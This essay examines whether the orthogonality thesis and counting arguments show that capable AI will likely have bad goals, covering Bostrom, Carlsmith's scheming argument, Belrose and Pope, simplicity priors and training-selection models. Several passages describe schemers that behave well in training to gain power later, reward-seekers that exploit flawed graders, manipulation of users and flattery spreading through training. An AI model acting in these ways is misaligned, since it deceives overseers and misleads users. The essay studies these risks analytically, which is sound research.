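Bostrom moves from possible goals towards likely ones in the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He begins by recalling that he found the link between intelligence and final values to be "extremely loose". This claim is stronger than the thesis he defended in the previous chapter. That thesis holds in world C, where every combination is possible, even though the link between intelligence and goals there is tight.

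He then argues that it is "no less possible", and technically a lot easier, to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating pi than one with the values people associate with wisdom. From this he concludes that the goal of the first superintelligence may be "random or reductionistic", "absent a special effort" to give it a better one.

Saying that one goal is "no less possible" than another leaves open which is more likely, just as a six is possible on both a fair die and a crooked one but not equally likely. The conclusion has to come from the claim about ease of building and a premise from the previous chapter. There Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants to get an AI working as quickly as possible and doesn't much care what it does as long as it behaves impressively. Such a programmer would choose a simple, meaningless goal because it is easier to code and for the AI to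 learn.

This extra premise concerns programmers' incentives, and it can support a claim about likelihood because it gives a reason to expect some goals more often than others. The orthogonality thesis contributes only the claim that intelligence won't prevent the programmer's choice from working. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom makes nearly the same comparison between pi and wiser values but draws no conclusion about what the first superintelligence may want.

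His phrase "random or reductionistic" also covers two predictions. A hurried programmer who picks the easiest goal will pick a simple one, which is a reason to expect "reductionistic" goals but not random ones, since people who choose what is easiest tend to make the same few choices. A prediction of random goals would need an explanation of how goals are randomly selected.

"Absent a special effort" makes the conclusion conditional. To get an overall probability, we also need to know how likely developers are to make the effort and how well it would work:

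$$P(\text{bad}) = P(\text{bad} \mid \text{effort})\,P(\text{effort}) + P(\text{bad} \mid \text{no effort})\,P(\text{no effort})$$

Suppose a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of a bad goal if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, and a 20 per cent chance if somebody does. If the chance of such an effort is 95 per cent, the overall probability of a bad goal is about 24 per cent. If the chance of an effort is only 5 per cent, the overall probability is about 87 per cent. Bostrom lists whether a project could shape a superintelligence's values satisfactorily among the "loose ends".

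The rest of his case relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi might therefore be dangerous, because people could get in its way and are made of atoms it could use. In terms of the table, instrumental convergence is a reason to count the columns for paperclips, pi and sand as harmful, but it doesn't help us fill them in.

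Bostrom's wording is cautious throughout. He writes that a superintelligence "could easily" have goals unlike ours and that extinction is "a plausible default outcome". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online summary that maps the book's main argument as premises and conclusions, is less careful. It presents the orthogonality thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals and do not determine them. Its conclusion is that a superintelligent system is "likely" to take control of all the Earth's resources and use humans as mere means to goals unlike our own. Instrumental convergence could support the part about resources. But no premise makes goals unlike ours likely, and a superintelligence that gathered resources to help people would not treat them as mere means.

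Bostrom still thinks we can sometimes predict a superintelligence's final goals before it exists, and he describes two ways to do so in the 2012 paper. If its designers are competent, we can predict its goals from what they want it to do. If it is a copy of a human brain, we can look at the person it was copied from, though the copying might corrupt that person's values. Both methods would work even if intelligence and goals were completely independent, because neither uses the system's intelligence as evidence.

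### Two premises and a conclusion about risk

Müller and Cannon set out what they consider the standard argument for existential risk from AI. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

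Their own objection is that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Even if one sense works for both, as Häggström argues in reply, there is still a gap, because the first premise describes a "realistic prospect" and the second describes what "can" happen. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large a probability counts as a risk.

Häggström takes a risk to be any probability above zero. On that definition, the argument comes close to working. A possible outcome can have probability zero, as the continuous example showed, but someone who is unsure what a superintelligence would want has good reason to give disaster a probability above zero. However, this definition makes the conclusion very weak. In world A, 3 per cent of highly intelligent systems are harmful, which most people would consider an appalling risk if one such system could end humanity. Both premises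 would be just as true if the figure were one in a billion.

Häggström is aware of the problem and warns in a footnote that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", which is not what he means. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years roughly in the same range as the 10 per cent suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord. But his reasons for that figure are in a book he wrote on the subject, and the two premises would be equally compatible with a figure a thousand times smaller.

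Müller and Cannon point out that even a very small chance of human extinction can be worth discussing because so much is at stake, and they end by saying that the risk deserves investigation in case they have made a mistake. This is sensible, but the size of the probability still matters. Anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war needs at least a rough idea of it. According to the post on the 2.5 theses, the more confident we are that AI will share our goals, the more weight we should give to competing concerns.

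At one point Müller and Cannon also treat the thesis as a claim about probability. They consider whether human extinction might be ethically best, and say the thesis is incompatible with a superintelligent being having "a higher probability of reaching this insight" than other intelligent beings. This is wrong if the thesis is about possibility. In World C, one goal is far more common among highly intelligent systems, but all the others remain possible. Even if intelligence and final goals were independent, a superintelligent being could still be more likely to reach the insight, because an ethical insight is a belief, and a more intelligent system might be better at reaching it without being any more likely to act on it.

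### What the possibility claim does support

The thesis does refute the inference from "this system is highly intelligent" to "this system must be good". This is useful because anyone who accepted that inference would have no reason to check a superintelligence's goals before switching it on. Even in worlds A and C, where assuming that a system is good would usually turn out well, 3 in 100 highly intelligent systems are harmful.

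Accepting the thesis can also change an estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that high intelligence guarantees good goals, and a 20 per cent chance of bad goals if it doesn't. Their overall estimate for bad goals is 10 per cent. If Bostrom then persuades them that there is no guarantee, it rises to 20 per cent. The post's claim that arguments for theoretical possibility have "virtually no bearing" on what to expect is therefore slightly too strong, because they matter to people who thought there might be a guarantee. But the 20 per cent figure doesn't come from Bostrom's argument, and someone who had already ruled out a guarantee has no reason to revise their estimate.

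The thesis counts equally against pessimists who think bad goals are inevitable. Yudkowsky contrasts it with two "inevitablist" views. One is that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its builders do. The other is that an AI built to make paperclips will reject that goal as stupid and come to value all sapient life. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, both views are false. Yudkowsky concludes that it is possible to build a nice AI, but that people who try and fail can't count on the AI to become nice by itself.

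The orthogonality thesis alone does not seem to support a gloomy forecast. Under the thesis, an intelligent system could have the goal of helping people just as it could have the goal of making paperclips. If being possible made intelligent paperclip maximisers likely, it would make intelligent philanthropists likely too.

The thesis also offers only limited reassurance about nice AI. Yudkowsky claims only that a nice AI is possible to the extent that people could explain what being nice involves if someone paid them a billion dollars. A design for such an AI might exist without anyone knowing how to find it, as Bostrom's footnote about practical difficulty allows. Yudkowsky adds that orthogonality has no bearing on whether researchers will want to build a nice AI or one that makes paperclips.

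## Ways of measuring the space of goals

The argument that capable systems will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad requires a way to measure the space of goals. There may be infinitely many possible goals, in which case "most" has no clear meaning without a measure. To support a forecast, the measure must also reflect how systems get their goals. People have proposed several measures, and they give very different answers.

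### A goal picked at random

In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky summarised the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to happen to prefer a diverse civilisation of sentient beings leading interesting lives.

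In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges takes this remark as conclusive evidence that Yudkowsky's case for AI doom rests on counting. Gyges compares that case to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise by chance because so few possible proteins work. The creationist argument fails because natural selection isn't chance, and Gyges thinks AI development isn't either.

But Gyges prints the remark straight after Yudkowsky's definition of the orthogonality thesis, with only an ellipsis between them. In the original it belongs to a separate thesis, *complexity of value*, the thesis that describing what people value takes a lot of information. The remark also describes only what would happen if a goal were random, without claiming that developers will pick goals at random. Gyges has a stronger case against a line from the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which makes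 a claim about real systems by calling a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks this claim makes sense only as a comparison of sizes, but someone could also defend it with an argument about how training works.

Even the conditional remark depends on what "randomly generated" means.

### Equal weight

The simplest answer is that every goal is equally likely. This follows from the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we know of nothing that favours one over another.

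Under the usual rules of probability, the goals on an infinite list can't all be equally likely. *God's Lottery*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why with an example from the philosophers Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong (not Stuart Armstrong). God picks a positive whole number, and every number has the same chance, *p*, of being picked. The chances have to add up to 1, but they add up to zero if *p* is zero and eventually exceed 1 if *p* is any larger. If *p* is one in a million, for example, the chances of the first two million numbers add up to 2. The same argument applies to the goals of making exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on.

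The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Each number can then have probability 0 while the whole lottery has probability 1. But we still need a way to compare infinite groups of goals. One candidate is *asymptotic density*, the limit of a group's share of the first *n* items as *n* grows. The even numbers have a density of one half, as expected.

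The density of a group of goals depends on the order in which we list them. Suppose there are infinitely many benign goals, such as looking after people while planting exactly *n* trees, and infinitely many harmful ones. If we alternate between them, half of all goals are benign. If we list one benign goal after every 99 harmful ones, the benign share is 1 per cent, although both lists contain every goal exactly once. Some groups have no density at all because their share never settles. For example, whole numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 10 per cent of the numbers up to 100 and about 90 per cent of those up to 1,000, and the share keeps swinging as the range grows. More recent theories give every ticket in an infinite lottery an infinitely small chance above zero, but they also give up the ordinary rule for adding infinitely many probabilities.

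We could avoid an infinite set of goals by considering only those with descriptions below some length. We could then give each goal the same probability, but we would have to decide what counts as one goal. If the list contains only "help people" and "make paperclips", half the goals are harmful. If we split "make paperclips" into steel, brass and plastic paperclips, three quarters are harmful. We could just as easily split "help people" into three goals instead, and then only a quarter would be harmful.

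### Bertrand's chords

In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem in which equal weights give three different answers. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

We might choose a chord by joining two random points on the circle. Once we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

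We could also choose a random radius, choose a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer, so the chord is longer than a side when the point falls in the inner half of the radius. The probability of this is 1/2.

We could also choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord with its midpoint there. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with the same center and half the radius. The smaller circle has (1/2)², or 1/4, of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

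The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem does have one right answer. If someone throws straws at the circle from far away, the probability shouldn't depend on the circle's exact position or size, and only the second method meets this condition. But in 2015 Alon Drory showed that Jaynes's kind of reasoning can support any of the three answers, depending on how the chord is produced. Straws give 1/2, a spinner that picks points on the circle gives 1/3, and darts that pick midpoints give 1/4.

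### Counting the ways of counting

In May 2026, a LessWrong contributor applied Bertrand's problem to arguments that AI will probably have bad goals because most goals are bad. The contributor compared choosing a measure to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, though Africa is about 14 times as large.

One commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because minds that value human happiness make up a large share of the space under almost none of the many ways to define it. The author answered that this was another counting argument, one that counts spaces instead of goals, and was open to the same objection.

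The author seems right about this. Suppose there are 100 candidate measures. In 99 of them, benign goals make up one millionth of the space, and in the other they make up 90 per cent. If each measure is equally likely to describe how AI systems get their goals, the probability of a benign goal is about 0.9 per cent. If the measure with the 90 per cent share has a 50 per cent chance of being the right description, the probability is about 45 per cent. The number of measures on each side doesn't determine which of these probabilities to use.

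The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that a measure favours a particular goal only if it contains very specific information. If an AIXI-like agent's goal were filled with random bits, so that shorter goals were more likely, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 that the agent wouldn't want to spend its time making anime cat-girls. The author broadly agreed but gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only an extremely small share would give it legs, yet legs are common because selection favours them.

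The author was reluctant to put any probability on what a superintelligence would want. The commenter offered an imaginary bet that paid a billion dollars if AI didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did, and said that anyone who takes the bet has a probability in mind. That is true, but taking the bet shows only that the person puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion.

In the end the two nearly agreed. Using numbers made up for illustration, the commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at almost zero. The estimate rose to about 20 per cent for a network that had learned from large amounts of data, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On these figures, the count gives a starting estimate of almost zero, and training accounts for nearly all of the final probability.

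### Belrose and Pope against indifference

The 2026 exchange followed an earlier dispute about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a counting argument for expecting them. A very wide range of goals could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument.

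Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which they generally don't. They blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it works for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way, and that it fails even there if we divide the outcomes differently. A die could in principle come to rest at any angle, and giving all angles equal probability would imply that dice often end up balanced on a corner. If we divide outcomes only into an event happening or not happening, every event has a probability of 50 per cent.

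Michael Huemer has suggested saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever explains the other variables. In Bertrand's problem, that might be the flight of the straw. Belrose and Pope don't accept this, and they argue that it wouldn't rescue the counting argument anyway. Goals would explain an AI's behaviour if it had a separate "goal slot" that drove everything it did. But they think an AI's goal is better understood as a summary of its behaviour, so the behaviour explains the goal. Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain what people do. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there.

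Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their argument against the principle of indifference can't support that figure, because if counting goals is a bad way to reach a high probability, dropping it leaves us with no estimate. They offer some reasons to think training disfavours schemers, but only briefly.

In reply, Carlsmith defended a version of the argument that he admits is not very rigorous. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should give a "hefty" probability to Bob having gone to a Chinese one. If we then learn that Bob went golfing the week before, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, Carlsmith doesn't think our estimate should change much.

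The probability of a Chinese meal is 1,000/1,101, or about 91 per cent, if we count restaurants, and a third if we count cuisines. Both are hefty, so Carlsmith's modest conclusion holds either way, but the 91 per cent figure depends on counting restaurants. The number of restaurants is also evidence about what people in the city like to eat, since restaurants without customers close. The number of possible goals isn't evidence of this kind, because which goals are possible doesn't depend on demand.

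Carlsmith has another example without this weakness. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, one in 1,000 seems a sensible starting probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. Belrose and Pope don't explain why this starting point is sensible. Unlike goals, though, people come in natural units, so there is only one way to count them. For goals, the example supports the weaker claim that if we have no idea what training favours, and many different goals would lead to scheming, it would be odd to feel sure that scheming won't happen. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about training could quickly outweigh this.

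### Weighting by simplicity

Bostrom's remark that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values suggests giving simple goals more weight. One way to do this is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit of program length. With *K* standing for the length of the shortest program, as in Taylor's formula, the weight of goal *g* is

$$w(g) = 2^{-K(g)}$$

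*Random utility function*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, uses this weighting to define a random goal, so "random" doesn't mean that all goals are equally likely. The weighting also avoids the problem with God's lottery, because the weights have a finite total as long as no program is the beginning of another, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

Suppose the goal of making paperclips takes 100 bits and the goal of looking after people takes 1,000. The ratio of their weights is

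$$\frac{2^{-100}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{900} \approx 8 \times 10^{270}$$

In a choice between these two, the benign goal has practically no chance. But there may be many benign goals. If 2⁹⁰⁰ different goals of 1,000 bits are benign, which is only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all the strings of that length, their combined weight equals that of the single paperclip goal.

Simplicity and counting are closely related. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called them "two sides of the same coin". A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory can be shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, because it doesn't have to describe the goal, and it also covers a vast number of goals.

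The result assumes that benign goals take so many more bits, which comes from complexity of value rather than the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, applies that idea to an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", and so must start with everything it needs to know about human values. He also notes that if the right goal were barely more complex than maximising diamonds, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build, even if paperclip maximisers are possible and simple.

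The length of a description also depends on the language. Suppose an AI already has a detailed model of what people want, because it needs one to predict what they will do. A goal can then refer to this model instead of repeating its contents. If "do what this model predicts people would want" takes 80 bits and paperclips still take 100, the benign goal is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the paperclip goal. A standard theorem limits how much a change of language can alter a description's length, but the limit can be as large as the model of what people want, which is more than enough here to reverse the order of the two goals.

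Under the model, some bad goals would also take few bits to specify. "Do what people will say they approve of" might take 78 bits, which would make it four times as likely as the benign goal. An AI with this goal might do best by manipulating people. MIRI's 2013 list compares a goal that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. So a benign goal could be much more likely than paperclips but less likely than a bad goal that closely resembles it.

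Belrose and Pope make a more basic objection. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely goals, "simple" just means "likely", and we must already know which goals are likely. If we choose it for another reason, we need an argument that training favours goals with short descriptions in that language. Carlsmith also finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the benefits of a simpler goal "seem to me quite small".

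Program length also doesn't reflect how long a program takes to run. A *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay thinks such a prior would count somewhat against schemers, because a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

Bostrom's remark was about how easy a goal is to build into an AI, which program length measures only roughly. A shorter goal is easier to write by hand, but training a model on human writing may produce ordinary helpfulness more easily than a lifelong goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

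### Weighting by network settings

A neural network calculates its outputs using many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Developers usually set the parameters at random before training, so there is already a probability distribution over settings, which makes them a more natural starting point than a list of goals. The commenter in the 2026 exchange considered every possible setting of an enormous language model's parameters. Some settings would presumably make the model superintelligent, and the commenter expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to make it friendly.

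A fraction of parameter settings differs from a fraction of goals because many settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input *x* by two parameters, *a* and *b*, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Of its nine settings, five always return zero, two return *x* and two return −*x*. Always returning zero is therefore one of three behaviours but accounts for five of the nine settings.

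*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews work which found that, in real networks, some behaviours are many orders of magnitude more common than others, and that the common ones tend to be simple. Counting parameter settings therefore favours simplicity, with the network's design serving as the description language. To turn this into a measure of goals, someone must still specify which behaviours count as having which goal.

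We also can't tell from a fraction of settings what training will produce. Only two of the nine settings in the example return *x*, but a training method that rewards returning *x* and works properly will find one of them every time. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated this kind of fraction for Pythia 31M, a small language model. They measured how far they could move its parameters in various directions before its behaviour changed noticeably, and used the distances to estimate the size of the region of settings that behave almost identically. The chance that the model's random starting distribution would produce a setting in that region was about one in 10^360,000,000, yet training produced one. They compare this chance to that of correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million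 times in a row. They don't know how accurate the estimate is, but even a very large error would leave the model an unlikely random draw.

One response might be to count only the parameter settings that do well in training. Pakman and colleagues tested how much this helps, using small image-recognition networks in which every parameter is either 1 or −1. They estimated how accurately a typical setting that gets every training image right would classify new images. They compared this with the accuracy of networks trained by *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce errors. The table gives their results for handwritten digits with the simplest of their three networks.

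| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Even among settings that fit the training data perfectly, the typical setting differs from the one that training produces. The gap narrowed with more data in most comparisons, but for a deeper network on the same digits it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

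If the gap almost disappeared in very large models, the fraction of settings might be a good guide to what training produces. Scherlis and Belrose are sympathetic to a weak form of this idea, in which training tends to end up in larger regions of settings, and these generalise better. They think the strong form, in which the chance of training reaching a setting depends only on how well it fits the data, is probably false for real networks. Neither paper measured goals. A schemer and an honest system might fit the training data equally well, so forecasting which one training would produce would require an estimate of how many settings there are of each kind.

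### What survives a change of measure

The claim that most capable systems would have bad goals doesn't hold up. In the simplicity example, adding a model of human wishes to the language used to describe goals was enough to change whether the paperclip goal or the benign goal was simpler.

Some weaker claims hold under any probability distribution. If every paperclip maximiser is harmful, a system can't be more likely to maximise paperclips than to be harmful. No more than ten goals can each have a probability of 10 per cent or more, because the total can't exceed 1. Out of a million goals, almost all must therefore be very unlikely. The intuition that the space of goals is vast is sound to this extent, and it gives good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that an AI will have one exact goal without evidence for that goal in particular. But this reasoning applies only to individual goals,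 so benign goals could be a small minority and together still have most of the probability.

The commenter's point about specific information is also partly right. Suppose benign goals have a share of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ under some measure that takes no account of what people want. Any process that gives them a probability of at least one half must favour them by a factor of at least 2⁸⁹⁹, which corresponds to at least 899 bits of information about which goals are benign. A process with no connection to human wishes would be extremely unlikely to supply that information.

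But 899 bits is less than twenty words of plain text, and developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. So the small share is not much of an obstacle if training puts the right information into a system's goals, but it is a serious one if that information only becomes part of the system's knowledge of what people want, which a paperclip maximiser would also find useful.

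## How training weights the goals a system ends up with

A language model gets its abilities from the text its developers train it on and from the scores they give its answers, and whatever goals it has come from the same places. A forecast about capable systems therefore needs the *training-induced distribution*, the probabilities of final goals among capable systems that come from the methods developers actually use. Writing *m* for a method and *g* for a goal, we have

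$$P(g \mid \text{capable}) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid \text{capable})\,P(g \mid m, \text{capable})$$

P(m | capable) is the share of capable systems that come from method *m*, and P(g | m, capable) is the share of capable systems from method *m* that end up with goal *g*.

As with Bostrom's "special effort", the likelihood that a system ends up with a given goal depends on how well each training method works and how often developers use it. It doesn't depend on the number of possible goals. Budgets and deadlines matter because they affect which method developers use.

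### Design and inheritance

Bostrom reasons about origins in this way before he states the thesis. He writes that an intelligent alien might well have motives to do with food, temperature, injury or offspring, because evolution would have produced it. An AI needn't care about any of these things, but it also has an origin, and his two ways of predicting its final goals, design and inheritance, both start from that origin.

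Designers' intentions predict a system's goals only if the designers are competent, and their competence is usually harder to establish than their intentions. A company may publish its plans, but its ability to carry them out is in doubt until someone has checked the result.

Language models inherit goals from people much less directly than a digital copy of a brain would. They learn from the writing of millions of people, which includes advice, propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers. A model can write a convincing murderer or saint without sharing that character's goals. Training on human writing therefore makes human-like goals more likely than they would be in a random program, but it is hard to say by how much. Bostrom warns that even a brain copy could have its values corrupted during "subsequent operation and enhancement". Developers enhance language models considerably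 after training them on human text, mostly with reinforcement learning.

Gyges thinks Yudkowsky relies on inheritance without noticing. In a podcast that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky says that human genetic engineering "literally is the solution to the alignment problem", given enough time. This makes sense if people with edited genes would keep roughly human values. Gyges asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to AI systems that developers build in small steps from existing ones, especially as researchers can read an AI's internal state directly. One answer is that a person with edited genes still grows a human brain, while a language model is only trained on text that humans wrote. This difference is a reason to trust inheritance less for AI, but it hardly shows that an AI inherits nothing.

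### Methods people could use

Three refinements of the thesis on Arbital concern methods that people could feasibly use, so they are closer to forecasts than a claim about all possible minds is. *Implementation dependence*, as Yudkowsky defines it, is the claim that these methods are varied enough to produce both AI that shares human values and AI that doesn't. *Value loadability* is the claim that at least one feasible method lets people install whatever goal they choose. *Pragmatic inevitability* is the claim that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that behaves as if it were optimising some particular goal G, perhaps alongside other goals.

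Yudkowsky overstates the case when he writes that implementation dependence negates scenarios that rely on pragmatic inevitability. If 99 out of 100 feasible methods produced paperclip maximisers and the other produced a friendly system, implementation dependence and pragmatic inevitability would both be true, with paperclips as G. Implementation dependence rules out only the stricter claim that every method produces the same goal.

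Counting methods has the same weakness as counting goals, because it ignores how likely developers are to use each method. If only one method produces friendly systems, nearly every developer might use it because customers prefer its products, or nobody might because it costs ten times as much. Even value loadability is of little use in forecasting unless developers adopt the method in question and choose good goals to load.

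The orthogonality thesis allows any combination of ability and goal, but a particular training method may create abilities and goals together. A developer who trains a system to tutor children can't first build the skill of tutoring and then decide what the system will want. The training that teaches it to explain fractions also rewards it for getting the child to understand them, or perhaps for getting the child to pass a test. A brilliant tutor that wants only paperclips is possible, but this kind of training may almost never produce one. To estimate how often it would, we need to know how training works.

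### Whether training resembles a random draw

Gyges mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) treats AI development as something like a random draw from an enormous space. Biology shows why this can mislead. The protein for seeing green light is very unlikely to arise from a random string of amino acids, but it is about 96 per cent similar to the protein for seeing red, so evolution could get from one to the other fairly easily. AI developers also start from earlier systems and data that people produced, and their training targets mostly reflect human concerns. Gyges writes, "We are not drawing at random, we are searching from where we are." On this view, predicting the next training run doesn't require a map of all possible minds.

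This is a good answer to anyone who infers disaster from the number of possible minds, but it leaves open where the search ends up. Gyges concedes that many values that concern human beings are bad for them, and gives negative utilitarianism as an example. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and an extreme version of the view could favour a world with nobody in it. An AI could learn goals like that from human data.

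Yudkowsky and Soares also call a mature AI's preferences "complicated, practically impossible to predict", but unpredictable preferences could still match ours. A burglar can't predict the combination of a safe, even though many owners use a birthday, which makes some combinations much more likely than others. To be confident of a mismatch, one needs a reason to think training seldom favours the goals people want.

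One such reason is that training can't distinguish between goals that earn the same score. An example from the book illustrates this, although Gyges regards it as one more counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that kept us around would change us, much as people turned wolves into dogs, because "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." An AI that developers reward for making its users happy might come to care about those people, or about having happy conversation partners of any kind. Both goals earn the same reward while all its conversation partners are human, but the difference would matter a great deal if the AI could create new ones that were easier to please.

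This argument requires only two goals that training fails to distinguish between and some reason to think a system could plausibly end up with the bad one, regardless of how many minds are possible.

Gyges also quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour does. Gyges considers this a better argument, though still one about the size of a space. The claim seems to be at least partly about feedback. False beliefs tend to get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, whereas a slightly wrong goal may cause no trouble until the system meets a situation its training didn't cover.

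### One score, several goals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple case of this kind. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right. Another system, meant to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

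Developers can fix the coin problem by moving the coin around during training, so that running to the right no longer works. This may not work on a *reward-seeker*, a model that tries to satisfy whatever it thinks is scoring it. The scorer, or *grader*, might be a program that runs tests on the model's code. A reward-seeker does the same thing as a model that shares the developers' aims when the grader rewards what the developers want, but it gets a higher score when the grader makes a mistake. Adding more training situations therefore can't disadvantage a reward-seeker that always predicts the grader correctly. Training can favour the model that shares the developers' aims only if the reward-seeker mispredicts the grader, or if something other than the score gives that model an advantage.

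*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), separates these influences. In their model, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. The result also depends on "implicit priors", which make some patterns more likely than others before selection has acted. They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes a starting probability. A simple version is

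$$P(g \mid \text{training}) = \frac{P_0(g)\,S(g)}{\sum_h P_0(h)\,S(h)}$$

where P₀(g) is the starting probability of motive *g*, S(g) is how strongly training favours the behaviour that *g* causes, and the sum covers every motive *h*, including *g* itself.

The table applies this formula to three motives, with invented numbers. With an accurate grader, training favours helping the user and pleasing the grader equally, each by a factor of 100 over doing careless work. With a flawed grader, it favours pleasing the grader by a further factor of 100.

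| Motive | Before selection | After an accurate grader | After a flawed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 30% | 94.7% | 23.0% |
| Please the grader | 1% | 3.2% | 76.5% |
| Do careless work | 69% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

An accurate grader removes most of the careless work but leaves the ratio between helping and pleasing unchanged at 30 to 1. The flawed grader reverses it. So we can learn little from a perfect training record about which of two equally rewarded motives a system has, and we have to look at the starting probabilities. Program length and fractions of parameter settings are both attempts to estimate something like P₀. Human data would also affect P₀, because helpfulness may be easy to learn for a model trained on a lot of text about helpful people.

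Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" much more loosely than Bostrom uses "final goal". One of their examples of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. They treat attributing motivations to an AI as a way to predict its decisions, and don't claim that each motivation corresponds to a part of the machine. We can therefore use their model to predict how a system is likely to act in a new situation, but we need a further argument to conclude that the system pursues anything for its own sake.

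### Traits that come along with the reward

Training can also make a trait more common without ever rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Leaving out a term for changes that selection doesn't cause, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

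For a language model, *z* can be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the factor by which training changes the weight of that answer. The bars mean averages, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than answers without it.

Suppose a model gives good answers half the time. Flattery appears in 80 per cent of its good answers and 40 per cent of its bad ones, so in 60 per cent overall. If training doubles the weight *w* of good answers, regardless of flattery, the average *w* is 1.5 and its covariance with flattery is 0.1. The flattery rate rises by 0.1/1.5, or about 7 percentage points, to 67 per cent. If training continues until every answer is good, and nothing else changes, the rate reaches 80 per cent.

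The experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a small artificial policy, in effect a table of probabilities for each action. It used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have a trait whose correlation with quality the experimenters could adjust. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, it couldn't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

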